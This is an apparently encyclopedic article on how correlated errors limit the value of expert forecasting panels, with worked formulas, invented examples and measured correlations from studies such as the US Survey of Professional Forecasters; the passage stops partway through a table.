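# Measured Error Correlations Among Expert Forecasters and Analysts

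## What correlated errors do to a panel of experts

Error correlation measures how far different experts make the same mistakes. It matters whenever someone combines several experts' answers to the same question, as central banks do with inflation forecasts. Averaging the answers usually helps because some experts guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. If all the experts guess too high for the same reason, their errors don't cancel, and forty experts who agree may provide little more information than two or three.

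Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 works on combining forecasts, traced the idea back to Laplace in 1818, and described the evidence that it improves accuracy as virtually unanimous. Some of this gain disappears when experts resemble one another. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), the standard work on how much is lost, showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. It also found that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low".

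### Error, variance and correlation

An expert's error is the estimate minus the true value. For a probability forecast, the true value is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so an expert who gave 70% to an event that happened has an error of −0.3.

Suppose three forecasters, A, B and C, predict inflation in four successive years. The figures are invented.

| Year | True value (%) | A's forecast | B's forecast | C's forecast | A's error | B's error | C's error |
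|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

Each forecaster's errors average zero, so the variance of the errors is the average of their squares. This is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5 for all three forecasters, so they are equally accurate.

To get the covariance of A and B, multiply their errors year by year and average the products: (2 + 4 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Dividing by the product of the two standard deviations, which is 2.5, gives the error correlation, ρ = 0.9. For A and C the products add up to zero, and so ρ = 0. (Four questions are far too few to estimate a correlation in practice.)

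The average of A and B has an error variance of 2.375, about 5% lower than that of either alone. The average of A and C has an error variance of 1.25, which is half that of either alone. C is therefore the better second adviser for someone who already employs A, because C does not repeat A's errors as B does. Comparing the accuracy of B and C would not reveal this, since they are equally accurate.

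### The effective number of experts

The equal-correlation model extends this to panels of any size. It assumes that all n experts have the same error variance σ² and that the errors of every pair of experts have the same correlation ρ. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) uses the model as a benchmark and also assumes that errors average zero.

The error of the panel's average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Its variance is therefore the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n−1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

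Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n−1)ρ] / n

The same quantity can be written as ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/n, which is easier to interpret. Each expert's error behaves like the sum of a common part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1−ρ)σ². Averaging divides the variance of the private part by n and leaves the common part unchanged. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) includes this remaining variance as a constant term due to correlation, which adding experts does not reduce. The formula is the same whether the common part comes from an event that nobody could have foreseen or a mistake that everyone could have avoided. Weighting the experts unequally does not help within this model because, as Fernandes shows, the simple average is already the best linear combination.

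The effective number of experts follows from a comparison. An average of m independent experts with the same individual accuracy has variance σ²/m. As Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, explain, Clemen and Winkler asked what number of independent experts would leave a decision maker with the same remaining uncertainty as the correlated panel. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives:

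Effective number = n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

As the panel size n grows, the equivalent number of independent experts approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With an error correlation of ρ = 0.3, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 3.33 independent experts.

| Error correlation ρ | 5 experts | 10 experts | 40 experts | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
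| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With an error correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, forty experts are as informative as about eight independent ones. At 0.3, going from ten experts to forty adds the equivalent of less than half an independent expert.

Survey statisticians use the same expression to correct for interviewing people in clusters, since forty residents of one street tell a pollster less than forty people from all over the country. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) identifies it with the design effect that Leslie Kish described in 1965. The results at the two extremes also hold when experts state probabilities. In the model of *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), independent experts each keep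 the weight they would have alone, so their evidence adds up. Replicated experts, with ρ = 1, share a single expert's weight and are no more accurate together than one of them.

Clemen reports that Robin Hogarth recommended consulting between 6 and 20 forecasters, while Libby and Blashfield found that the first two or three forecasts gave most of the improvement. These positions are closer than they look, because under the equal-correlation formula, n experts achieve a share 1 − 1/n of the maximum variance reduction possible from averaging, whatever ρ is. Two experts give half of that maximum, three give two thirds, six give 83% and twenty give 95%. The correlation determines the maximum itself, which is 90% of a single expert's error variance at ρ = 0.1 but only 20% at ρ = 0.8.

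Hogarth published a formula of the same shape in 1978, and Broomell and Budescu call the two essentially equivalent. But Hogarth's formula uses the correlation between the experts' judgements, while the one above uses the correlation between their errors. If true values vary a lot from question to question, competent experts' judgements vary with them, so the judgements correlate strongly even when the errors are independent. For example, if the true values have four times the variance of the errors, the correlation between judgements (the agreement correlation) is 4/(4+1) = 0.8. Using 0.8 as the error correlation would lead someone to count forty independent experts as 1.2.

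### Why the number is so low, and where the formula fails

In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) used the Mahalanobis distance to give a geometric intuition for a result they called surprising. This distance measures how far apart two points are relative to the spread of the data along the line between them.

Each round of n forecasts can be plotted as one point in n-dimensional space, with an axis for each expert. If the true value rises by one unit, all the forecasts should rise by one unit, which moves the point along the diagonal. Independent errors scatter the points in a round cloud. Positively correlated errors stretch the cloud along that same diagonal, because a shared error also moves all the forecasts together. A change in the true value then looks like a shared error. With forty experts and ρ = 0.3, the variance of the cloud is 12.7σ² along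 the diagonal and only 0.7σ² in any direction across it. The one-unit shift has a squared length of 40, and 40 divided by 12.7 is 3.1, the effective number in the table.

Morrison and Schmittlein also showed that Clemen and Winkler's formula gives bizarre results as the error covariance matrix approaches singularity, where one expert's error can be calculated exactly from the others'. This happens in the general version, which allows unequal variances and assumes that the decision maker knows every covariance and weights the experts optimally. The equal-correlation version avoids the problem at high ρ, where its result approaches the equivalent of one expert.

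Suppose one expert's errors have a variance of 1 and another's have a variance of 4. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the weaker expert adds nothing. By the general formula, the pair is worth about 13 independent experts of the better one's quality at a correlation of 0.99, and about 126 at 0.999. The algebra is correct. If the second expert's error were always exactly double the first's, twice the first estimate minus the second would equal the truth. But this requires knowing the correlation more precisely than any track record of experts allows.

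According to Clemen's review, Newbold and Granger found in 1974 that weighted averages based on estimated correlations performed poorly, and later work on a large forecasting competition confirmed it. The usual lesson is to ignore correlations when choosing the weights. Correlations still matter when judging how far to trust the resulting average, because ignoring them treats forty experts as forty independent sources.

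### Panels made up of schools

In real panels, ρ varies from pair to pair. If the experts have equal variances, the formula for a simple average is still exact when ρ is replaced by the mean of all the pairwise correlations. But the value of adding another expert depends on how strongly that expert's errors correlate with those of the current members.

If forty experts belong to four schools of ten, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 within each school and none between schools, each school is equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.56, independent experts, and the whole panel to 6.25. Adding members to the existing schools could never raise the panel's total above 6.67, but adding a fifth school of ten would raise it to 7.8. For less regular patterns of correlation, there may be no exact figure. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) gives the equivalent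 number of independent experts exactly in some cases and only upper and lower bounds in others.

When the most accurate forecasters are not the ones whose errors covary least, the best mix depends on the size of the panel. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* concludes that the most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, but that the type whose members covary least should dominate a large one. This is because the private part of an average's variance shrinks as n grows, while the covariance stays. Suppose specialists have an error variance of 1.0 and a covariance of 0.5, and a more mixed group has a variance of 1.5 and a covariance of 0.3. The average of three specialists has a variance of 0.67, against 0.70 for three forecasters from the mixed group. With twenty of each, the mixed group does much better, with a variance of 0.36 against 0.53.

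### Shared bias

So far the errors have averaged zero over many questions. If instead every expert tends to err by the same amount b in the same direction, the expected squared error of the panel's average becomes:

b² + σ²[1 + (n−1)ρ] / n

The b² term does not contain n, so adding experts with the same bias does not reduce it. If each expert's estimates are 5 points too high on average, the panel's average will also be 5 points too high on average, whether the panel has four members or four thousand. Someone who knew b could correct for the bias by subtracting b from the panel's average.

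A constant bias also leaves ρ unchanged, because variance and covariance measure errors from their own means. A panel can therefore have a high effective number and still be badly wrong. If forty experts have independent errors with σ = 10 and a shared bias of 5, the formula gives an effective number of 40. But the expected squared error is 125 for a single expert and 27.5 for the panel, an improvement by a factor of only 4.5. Measuring the errors from zero counts the bias as something the experts share, and gives a correlation of 25/125 = 0.2 and an effective number of 4.5. The second figure is the relevant one for someone who cannot correct the bias.

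### When an average still beats one member

Even when experts are biased or their errors are correlated, the average of their estimates never has a larger squared error than the expected squared error of one expert picked at random. On any question, the squared error of the average equals the experts' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates around their mean. If the truth is 10 and two experts say 12 and 16, their squared errors are 4 and 36, which average 20. Their average estimate, 14, has a squared error of 16, even though both experts were too high.

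The comparison is less simple when the decision maker has some ability to spot the better experts. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) allow for this by giving some members a higher chance of selection than others. A simple average can then do worse than selecting one member, although they prove that some rule for combining the judgements, fixed in advance, always does better. The full paper, *When is a crowd wise?*, reports that even with bias and correlation, selection beats a simple average only when the decision maker is almost certain to pick a highly skilled judge.

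Whether averaging a panel beats choosing one expert depends on the panel. Suppose one of ten experts has an error variance of 1, the other nine have 16, and all errors are independent. The average has an error variance of 1.45, and choosing a single expert is better only if the chance of picking the best one exceeds 97%. If the errors of the nine weaker experts instead have correlations of 0.5 with one another, the variance of the average rises to 7.21 and the required chance falls to 59%. Strong correlation among mediocre experts therefore strengthens the case for looking for a good one, at least where skill differs this much and track records show who is better.

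*When is a crowd wise?* also shows that a crowd has the greatest advantage when its members' judgements systematically differ as much as possible, so that one member's error offsets another's, and not when they are independent, as is commonly believed. A large panel can gain little from this, because the pairwise correlations among n experts cannot all be below −1/(n−1), which is −0.026 for forty experts.

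### High correlation and good experts

A high ρ limits how much accuracy a panel gains from adding experts, but it doesn't indicate how accurate each expert is. An expert with an error variance of 4 is as accurate as the average of 25 independent experts with a variance of 100 each, even if the first expert's colleagues all make nearly the same errors as that expert.

Correlation can rise because experts improve. Suppose everyone's error has a common part with variance 1, caused by events nobody could have foreseen, and a private part with variance 3. Then ρ is 0.25, and forty experts are equivalent to 3.7 independent ones. If better training cuts the variance of the private part to 0.25, ρ rises to 0.8 and the same panel is equivalent to only 1.2. Yet each expert's error variance has fallen from 4 to 1.25, and the error variance of the panel's average has fallen slightly, from 1.08 to 1.01.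 The effective number is low in the second case because a single expert is nearly as good as the whole panel.

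## How to measure error correlation from a track record

Measuring error correlation requires a set of questions that several experts have answered and whose true values are now known. In the invented record below, three forecasters, D, E and F, predicted the sales of six products, in thousands of units.

| Product | Actual sales | D's forecast | E's forecast | F's forecast | D's error | E's error | F's error |
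|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 21 | 21 | 20 | +5 | +5 | +4 |
| 2 | 25 | 27 | 27 | 26 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 23 | 25 | 22 | 22 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 23 | 22 | 25 | 22 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| 6 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 26 | −1 | −1 | +4 |

The three are equally accurate. Each has a mean error of +1, an error variance of 5 and a mean squared error of 6.

### Start from errors, not judgements

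The forecasts of D and E correlate at 0.95, and F's forecasts correlate at 0.90 with those of each colleague. The errors correlate much less, at 0.7 for D and E and 0.4 for the other two pairs. Most of the agreement between forecasts arises because product 3 sold badly and product 2 sold well, and all three forecasters knew enough to predict both results. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, gives the example of volcanologists, who will all give large numbers for an eruption's volume in cubic metres and small numbers for a lava dome's weekly growth in metres.

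Even independent errors go with an agreement correlation of 0.8 when the true values have four times the variance of the errors. But an agreement correlation can still be useful to someone who also knows how much the judgements and the errors vary. Subtracting one expert's judgement from another's cancels the true value, so the difference between two judgements is also the difference between two errors. If the two experts have equal variances, it follows that:

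ρ = 1 − (1 − agreement correlation) × (variance of judgements / variance of errors)

For D and E, the judgements have a variance of 29 and the errors a variance of 5, so the formula converts the agreement correlation of 0.948 into an error correlation of 0.7. For a pair with independent errors, an agreement correlation of 0.8, and judgements with five times the variance of the errors, it gives an error correlation of 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.

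Researchers often publish correlations without saying which kind they are. Broomell and Budescu list several to support the view that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile: 0.60 for sales forecasts at *Time* magazine, 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. The economic figures are correlations between the forecast errors of four econometric models of the US economy, from Clemen and Winkler's *Combining Economic Forecasts* (1986).

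The *Time* figure of 0.6 is an agreement correlation, which Broomell and Budescu describe as the mean correlation between judges. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, later quoted it in a warning that dependence between experts destroys information. Treating it as an error correlation is a natural mistake, but doing so makes the *Time* panel look worse than it was. The forecasters' published accuracy figures imply that their error correlation was probably nearer 0.35 (calculated below).

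The sports range comes from Winkler (1971), in *Probabilistic Prediction*, and the medical range from Winkler and Poses (1993), in *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*. Broomell and Budescu do not say whether either range gives correlations between judgements or between errors, and the difference could be large. If the sports figures are correlations between judgements, and the judgements varied three times as much as the errors, the error correlations would range from 0.52 to 0.91. Neither range should be used as it stands in the formula for the effective number of experts.

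### Decide what to do about mean errors

Each forecaster in the table was too high by 1 on average. Subtracting this mean from the errors before multiplying them gives covariances of 3.5 for D and E and 2 for each of the other pairs. The average covariance is 2.5, and dividing it by the variance of 5 gives ρ = 0.5. Without the subtraction, the average product of two forecasters' errors is 3.5 and the mean squared error is 6, so the ratio rises to 0.58.

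With ρ = 0.5, the three forecasters are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and the formula gives an error variance of 3.33 for their average. The mean squared error of their average over the six products is 4.33. The difference of 1 is the square of their shared bias, which the formula leaves out.

A buyer who plans to subtract 1 from the panel's next forecast should therefore use 0.5, and one who plans to use the forecast unadjusted should use 0.58. Leaving the mean errors in also correctly accounts for biases that differ between experts. If D averaged 1 too high and E averaged 1 too low, the product of their biases would be −1, which would lower the measured correlation. The correlation should be lower in that case because the two biases cancel when the forecasts are averaged.

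However, a short record gives a poor estimate of the bias. Each mean error in the table has a standard error of 1, as large as the mean itself. All three forecasters show the same bias, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because their errors are correlated.

Clemen and Winkler faced the same difficulty, with 45 or 46 observations for each of their series. All four of their models overpredicted the growth of real output four quarters ahead, by an average of 0.97 to 1.39 percentage points, but none of these averages differed significantly from zero. The four models' errors had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 at that horizon, so the four averages together provided little more evidence than one alone. Correcting each model's forecasts for its average error made the combined forecasts slightly worse.

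### Divide the average covariance by the average variance

With more than two experts, there are multiple pairwise correlations to combine into one number. Dividing the average covariance over all pairs by the average variance over all experts is better than the more obvious method of averaging the correlations.

The two methods agree for D, E and F because the three have equal error variances. Ignoring mean errors, if F's errors were all twice as large, the pairwise correlations would not change and would still average 0.5. But the average covariance would be 3.83 and the average variance 10, giving ρ = 0.38. The actual error variance of the three-person average would be 5.89. The equal-correlation formula gives exactly this value with ρ = 0.38, but gives 6.67 with ρ = 0.5.

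*On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) proves that, for any panel, the mean squared error of a k-expert average, averaged over all possible groups of k experts, equals the average variance times [1 + (k−1)ρ]/k, where ρ is the ratio above. This holds even when the experts have unequal variances and correlations, so the equal-correlation model gives the right answer for a randomly chosen group. It can be badly wrong for a particular group. The average of D and E has a mean squared error of 5.25, while the average of D and F has 4.5.

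Diebold and colleagues assume forecast errors have a mean of zero, so their formula uses squares and products of the errors without subtracting the mean. When a record has a shared bias, the formula gives the version of ρ that includes the bias (0.58 in the table).

These calculations require errors on one scale. Sales in thousands of units are comparable from product to product, but many expert panels answer questions in metres, tonnes and dollars. Percentage errors remove the units but can become enormous when the true value is small. Cooke examined 10,189 expert forecasts and found that the running average of their absolute percentage errors never converged, because larger and larger errors kept appearing. For one quantity with a tiny true value, even the panel's average forecast was wrong by eight orders of magnitude. A single such question can determine the whole covariance. Taking logarithms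 of the forecast and the true value before subtracting usually helps with positive quantities, because a forecast ten times too high then counts as much as one ten times too low.

### Work back from a crowd-size curve

Many studies publish no individual errors but do report how accuracy improved as they averaged more forecasts. That is enough. Let R be the mean squared error of an average of k forecasts divided by that of a typical single forecaster. Under the formula above R = [1 + (k−1)ρ]/k, and solving for ρ gives:

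ρ = (kR − 1)/(k − 1)

In the table, the three pairs have mean squared errors of 5.25, 4.5 and 4.5, which average 4.75. Dividing by 6 gives R = 0.792 and ρ = 0.58. The average of all three forecasters has a mean squared error of 4.33, so R = 0.722, and ρ is again 0.58. The curve includes the shared bias because published accuracy figures are calculated from the differences between forecasts and outcomes, without subtracting the mean errors.

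R must compare the group with the average member, not the best one, and the group's forecast must be the simple average of its members' forecasts, not the median. The rate at which the curve flattens is the same whatever the correlation, so finding that most of the gain came from the first five forecasters doesn't help to estimate ρ.

The *Time* magazine data make a good test. In *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, Ashton and Ashton (1985) asked 13 executives, managers and sales staff at the magazine's publisher to forecast how many pages of advertising *Time* would sell in a year. Each person made 42 forecasts, one as of the end of each of the first three quarters of every year from 1965 to 1978. For each forecast, everyone received the same five facts, including the quarter and the number of pages advertisers had already committed to for the year. The cases came in random order without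 dates, so nobody could rely on memories of a particular year.

Ashton and Ashton averaged the forecasts of every possible group of every size. The mean absolute percentage error fell from 10.52% for one forecaster to 8.89% for two and 7.19% for all thirteen. The formula uses squared errors, not absolute ones. If errors are roughly normal and centred on zero, a group's mean squared error is proportional to the square of its mean absolute error. These squares then have to be averaged over groups. Squaring the average error instead would give too low a figure, because accuracy varied widely, from an error of 3.85% for the best forecaster to 20.24% for the worst. The average square equals the square of the average error plus the variance between groups, and Ashton and Ashton report both the average and the variance.

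For single forecasters the average square is 10.52² + 4.34² = 129.5, and for the full group it is 7.19² = 51.7, which gives R = 0.40 and ρ = 0.35. Groups of two, three, five, seven and ten also give ρ between 0.34 and 0.35. With true squared errors, ρ would have to be the same at every group size, so this consistency suggests that converting from absolute errors introduces little error. Squaring the averages and ignoring the differences between forecasters would have given ρ = 0.42.

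At an error correlation of 0.35, the thirteen forecasters are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. Using the agreement correlation of 0.60 in the formula instead would give 1.6.

When forecasters join and leave a panel, the table of their errors has gaps. Diebold and colleagues handle this by randomly drawing k of the forecasters available in each period, computing the mean squared error of the resulting series of averages, and repeating the process 30,000 times. A complete table doesn't require random draws, because the ratio of average covariance to average variance gives the whole curve of error against k.

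### Convert sign correlations

When a panel's questions use different units, researchers sometimes ignore the size of the errors, which keeps any single large error from dominating the result. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, follow a method of Jouini and Clemen's. They give an expert a score of 1 on each question where the expert's median estimate was above the true value and −1 otherwise, and then correlate the scores.

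In the table, each forecaster was above the truth on three products and below it on three. Any two of them were on the same side for four products out of six, so the sign correlation is (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3 for every pair. This is not comparable with an ordinary correlation. Two normally distributed errors that are each as likely to be positive as negative, and have correlation r, fall on the same side of zero with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The sign correlation s is twice this probability minus 1, which rearranges to:

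r = sin(πs/2)

For s = 1/3 the result is 0.5, the same as the average of the ordinary correlations after subtracting the mean errors. (The invented figures make the match exact. A real record of six questions would rarely come so close.)

The conversion assumes that errors are normal and equally likely to be too high or too low. The second assumption often fails. In Kallen and Cooke's worked example, eight experts on how pollutants disperse in the air answered 23 seed questions. Their average sign correlation was 0.55, which converts to 0.76, but they tended to guess low. Each expert's estimate was above the true value on between 17% and 48% of the questions, and on eight questions none of the estimates was above it.

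When an expert's errors fall mostly on one side of the truth, the sign correlation understates the dependence. In this panel the first expert was above the truth on 4 questions and the second on 11, including all 4 of the first expert's. Their sign correlation is 0.479, the highest possible with those totals, but it converts to only 0.68. The whole-panel figure of 0.76 is therefore probably too low. An expert who is always above or always below the truth has scores with no variance, so the sign correlation is undefined.

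### Separate shocks from misjudgements

Suppose an unforeseeable strike had cut sales of product 1 by 4. Without the strike, the errors on that product would have been +1, +1 and 0, and the error correlation for the six products would have been −0.07 instead of 0.5, so the three forecasters would have looked independent. The measured 0.5 correctly describes their errors, but it came from the strike and not from any similarity in how they think.

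An expert's error on a question is the sum of the common shock, the shared misjudgement and a private error. If these parts are uncorrelated with one another, ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from the first two. With shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, ρ is 0.8. After the shock is removed, the shared misjudgement accounts for 0.2 of the remaining 0.4, so the correlation falls to 0.5. In general, removing a shock with share s leaves a correlation of (ρ − s)/(1 − s).

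Which figure to use depends on the question. A company deciding how much stock to hold should use 0.8, because it needs to know how far sales may end up from the panel's forecast, even if the cause is a strike that the forecasters could not have foreseen. Someone who wants to know whether agreement among the experts is good evidence that they have read the available information correctly should use 0.5, because a future strike has no bearing on that. The same applies to questions about existing facts, such as the volume of oil in a field. Later events cannot change the answer to these questions, so a correlation taken from forecasts of the future will usually be too high for them.

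Forty experts are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones if the shock is included in their errors (a correlation of 0.8) and to 2.0 if it is excluded (a correlation of 0.5), a smaller difference than one might expect. An additional expert reduces the error variance by the same amount either way, because private error is 0.2 of the original variance in both cases. Averaging forty forecasts removes almost all of that private error, leaving about 0.8 of the original variance with the shock and 0.2 without it.

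Shocks and shared misjudgements both push experts' errors the same way, so separating them requires information beyond the errors themselves about what a forecaster could have known at the time. The error variance of the best forecasting method then available sets an upper limit on the shock's variance, because that method's error contains the whole shock. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and a statistical model using the same information had 70% of the typical expert's error variance. The shock's share of the expert's error variance is then at most 0.7, and the correlation without the shock is at least (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7) = 0.33. This limit is less reliable if the best method is picked in hindsight, because that method may have been lucky.

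### Allow for yes-or-no outcomes

Common shocks are especially large when the outcome is yes or no. If each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and forecasters' stated probabilities scatter independently around 70% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the forecasters share no misjudgement. But each outcome is either 1 or 0, so every forecaster's error includes the gap between the outcome and 0.7. That gap has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, compared with 0.01 for the independent scatter, so the error correlation is 0.21/0.22 = 0.95.

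Averaging forty of these forecasters improves the expected Brier score only from 0.22 to 0.21, but it cuts the variance of the forecast around the true probability from 0.01 to 0.00025. An insurer sets prices by the probability rather than by a single outcome, so for that purpose the forty are as useful as forty independent forecasters. An analyst who looked only at their measured error correlation of 0.95 would have treated them as a single forecaster.

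The physicians in the medical figures also judged a yes-or-no outcome, whether an intensive-care patient would survive. Winkler and Poses found all four types of physician reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the patients given an 80% chance of survival did survive. For calibrated forecasts, the variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the stated probabilities plus the variance of the errors. Suppose 80% of patients survive, so that the outcomes have a variance of 0.16, and that 0.06 of this is variance in the stated probabilities and 0.10 is error. Agreement correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 would then mean error correlations of 0.86 to 0.87. Agreement is usually higher than error correlation, but here it is lower because the errors vary more than the judgements do.

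An unexpected outcome produces a shared error even when the judgements are collected separately. *Are two (inexperienced) heads better than one (experienced) head?* used independent assessments of 269 successive intensive-care admissions by an intern or resident, a critical care fellow and an attending physician. Each unexpected death still counted as an error for all three.

### Ask how many questions the estimate rests on

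Dropping product 1 from the table changes ρ from 0.5 to −0.07, so all of the positive correlation came from one product out of six. A different six products could easily have given 0.8.

For normal errors that fit the equal-correlation model, the standard error of ρ with n experts and T unrelated questions is approximately:

(1 − ρ)[1 + (n−1)ρ] × √(2 / [n(n−1)T])

With ρ = 0.5 and two experts, the standard error is 0.24 for ten questions and 0.075 for a hundred. Adding experts reduces it only up to a point, because the same shocks affect all of them on each question. With forty experts and ten questions, it is still 0.12. Two standard errors either side of 0.5 is a range of 0.27 to 0.73, so the ceiling on the effective number of experts could be anywhere from 3.7 down to 1.4.

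Estimates from real records are less precise than the formula implies. Diebold and colleagues had 219 quarters of US economic forecasts from a panel that in recent decades has had about forty members. For inflation, where they estimate ρ at around 0.6, the formula would give a standard error of 0.02, but they resampled their data and got 0.07 to 0.08. Economic errors are occasionally extreme, and errors in neighbouring quarters can resemble each other, so 219 quarters hold less information than 219 unrelated questions. The problem is plainer in the *Time* study, where each person's 42 forecasts concern only 14 annual totals, each forecast three times. Anyone resampling such a record should draw whole years, keeping all the experts' errors for a year together.

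Too few questions can also make dependent experts look independent. Kallen and Cooke tested for independence in 26 expert panels and rejected it in about half, which they thought might be a weaker sign of dependence than many people would have expected. But they rejected it in 10 of the 11 panels with 19 or more seed questions, and in only 2 of the 15 panels with 15 or fewer. Probably most of the small panels were dependent too, and the test could not detect it.

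Errors in the estimated correlations do the most damage when someone uses the individual correlations and not just their average. Clemen and Winkler tried weighting their four models by a covariance matrix estimated from the previous five quarters. In one quarter the models forecast growth of between 3.3% and 8.5%, the optimal weights ranged from −2.4 to 3.4, and the combined forecast was −9.0%. Actual growth was 6.8%. They got better results when they blended the estimated matrix with a prior one in which every pair of models had the same correlation, 0.7. A panel with ten or twenty scored questions needs the same kind of prior, estimated from the records of similar experts who have answered many more questions.

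## Economic and financial forecasters

Economists have forecast the same few quantities every quarter for more than half a century, and official statistics later show how wrong each forecast was. Few other experts have left such a long record. Much of it comes from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in late 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run the survey since 1990.

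### The US Survey of Professional Forecasters

Diebold and colleagues studied the survey's forecasts of output growth and inflation from 1968 to mid-2023. Each forecast is of the annualized change in a single quarter, one to four quarters ahead. They estimated ρ by fitting the equal-correlation model to the survey's crowd-size curve. Standard errors are in brackets, and the last two columns give the effective number for a panel of forty, calculated from the formula.

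| Quarters ahead | ρ, growth | ρ, inflation | Forty experts, growth | Forty experts, inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 (0.04) | 0.58 (0.08) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.64 (0.07) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.83 (0.03) | 0.63 (0.07) | 1.2 | 1.6 |

For next-quarter growth, the average of five forecasts has a mean squared error 84% as large as a single forecaster's, and the average of fifteen has one 82% as large. For inflation, the figures are 66% and 61%. As more forecasters are added, the error levels off at about 80% for growth and 60% for inflation. Diebold and colleagues conclude that five to ten representative forecasters provide nearly all the benefit of averaging, and that the survey might work with fewer participants.

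These estimates include any shared bias, but for growth this probably matters little. If the whole panel had overpredicted next-quarter growth by an average of one percentage point, removing that bias would lower ρ only from 0.80 to 0.79. Removing a shared bias of half a point from the inflation forecasts would lower ρ slightly more, from 0.58 to 0.55.

Diebold and colleagues also checked how far the forecasters departed from equal correlation. They took ten people who answered every survey from 2010 to 2019 and compared their error variances and covariances. For growth, every covariance was within 10% of the median covariance, so it hardly mattered which of the ten someone consulted. For inflation many variances and covariances were further from the median, some by more than 30%. A buyer of inflation forecasts therefore has more to gain from choosing panel members whose errors differ. (Those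 ten years contained no US recession, and the pattern might look different in a more turbulent decade.)

### Why growth errors are more correlated than inflation errors

Diebold and colleagues attribute the gap to the state of economic theory. Simple models that extrapolate from recent quarters describe short-term US growth about as well as any others, so forecasters tend to agree. Inflation is harder to model, so forecasters use a wider set of models and their errors offset one another more.

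The published variances show that forecasters disagreed more about growth than about inflation in absolute terms, though less relative to total error variance. Next-quarter growth errors had a variance of 18.6. With ρ = 0.80, about 14.9 of this was common to all forecasters and 3.7 was private. Inflation errors had a variance of 3.7, of which 2.1 was common and 1.5 private. Individual growth forecasts had a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points around the panel's average, compared with 1.2 for inflation. Growth has the higher correlation because its common error variance was seven times that of inflation, which more than offset its larger private errors.

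*Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) uses the same split, treating the uncertainty of a typical forecast as the disagreement among forecasters plus the variance of future shocks common to all of them. Disagreement is therefore a poor substitute for uncertainty when common shocks are large. In the US survey, disagreement accounts for only about a fifth of the typical squared error for growth and two fifths for inflation. The panel's average growth forecast was typically wrong by 3.9 points, but the spread among forecasters was 1.9 points, so using the spread as the margin of error would have made the average forecast seem about twice as accurate as it was.

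The spread of the forecasts still gives some indication of how accurate their average is. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) examined the survey's forecasts of nominal output and found that the panel's average tended to be further from the truth when its members disagreed more. Wide disagreement is therefore a reason to distrust the average, though the average can still be wrong when the members agree closely.

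### The survey's first decade

An earlier study of the same survey allows a rough check on these figures. Zarnowitz (1992), in *The Accuracy of Individual and Group Forecasts*, followed 79 forecasters who each answered at least 12 of the 42 surveys between late 1968 and early 1979. Zarnowitz divided each forecaster's root mean squared error by that of the group's average forecast over the same quarters. Most of the mean ratios were about 1.1, so the typical individual's error was about 10% larger than the group's.

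Zarnowitz did not publish error correlations, but they can be calculated from the ratios. Squaring a ratio and inverting it gives the group's mean squared error relative to the individual's, which is one point on a crowd-size curve. The calculation below also allows for differences between individuals and assumes 43 forecasters per survey, the average implied by Zarnowitz's participation figures.

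| Quarters ahead | Real growth | Inflation | Unemployment rate | Spending on durable goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current quarter) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

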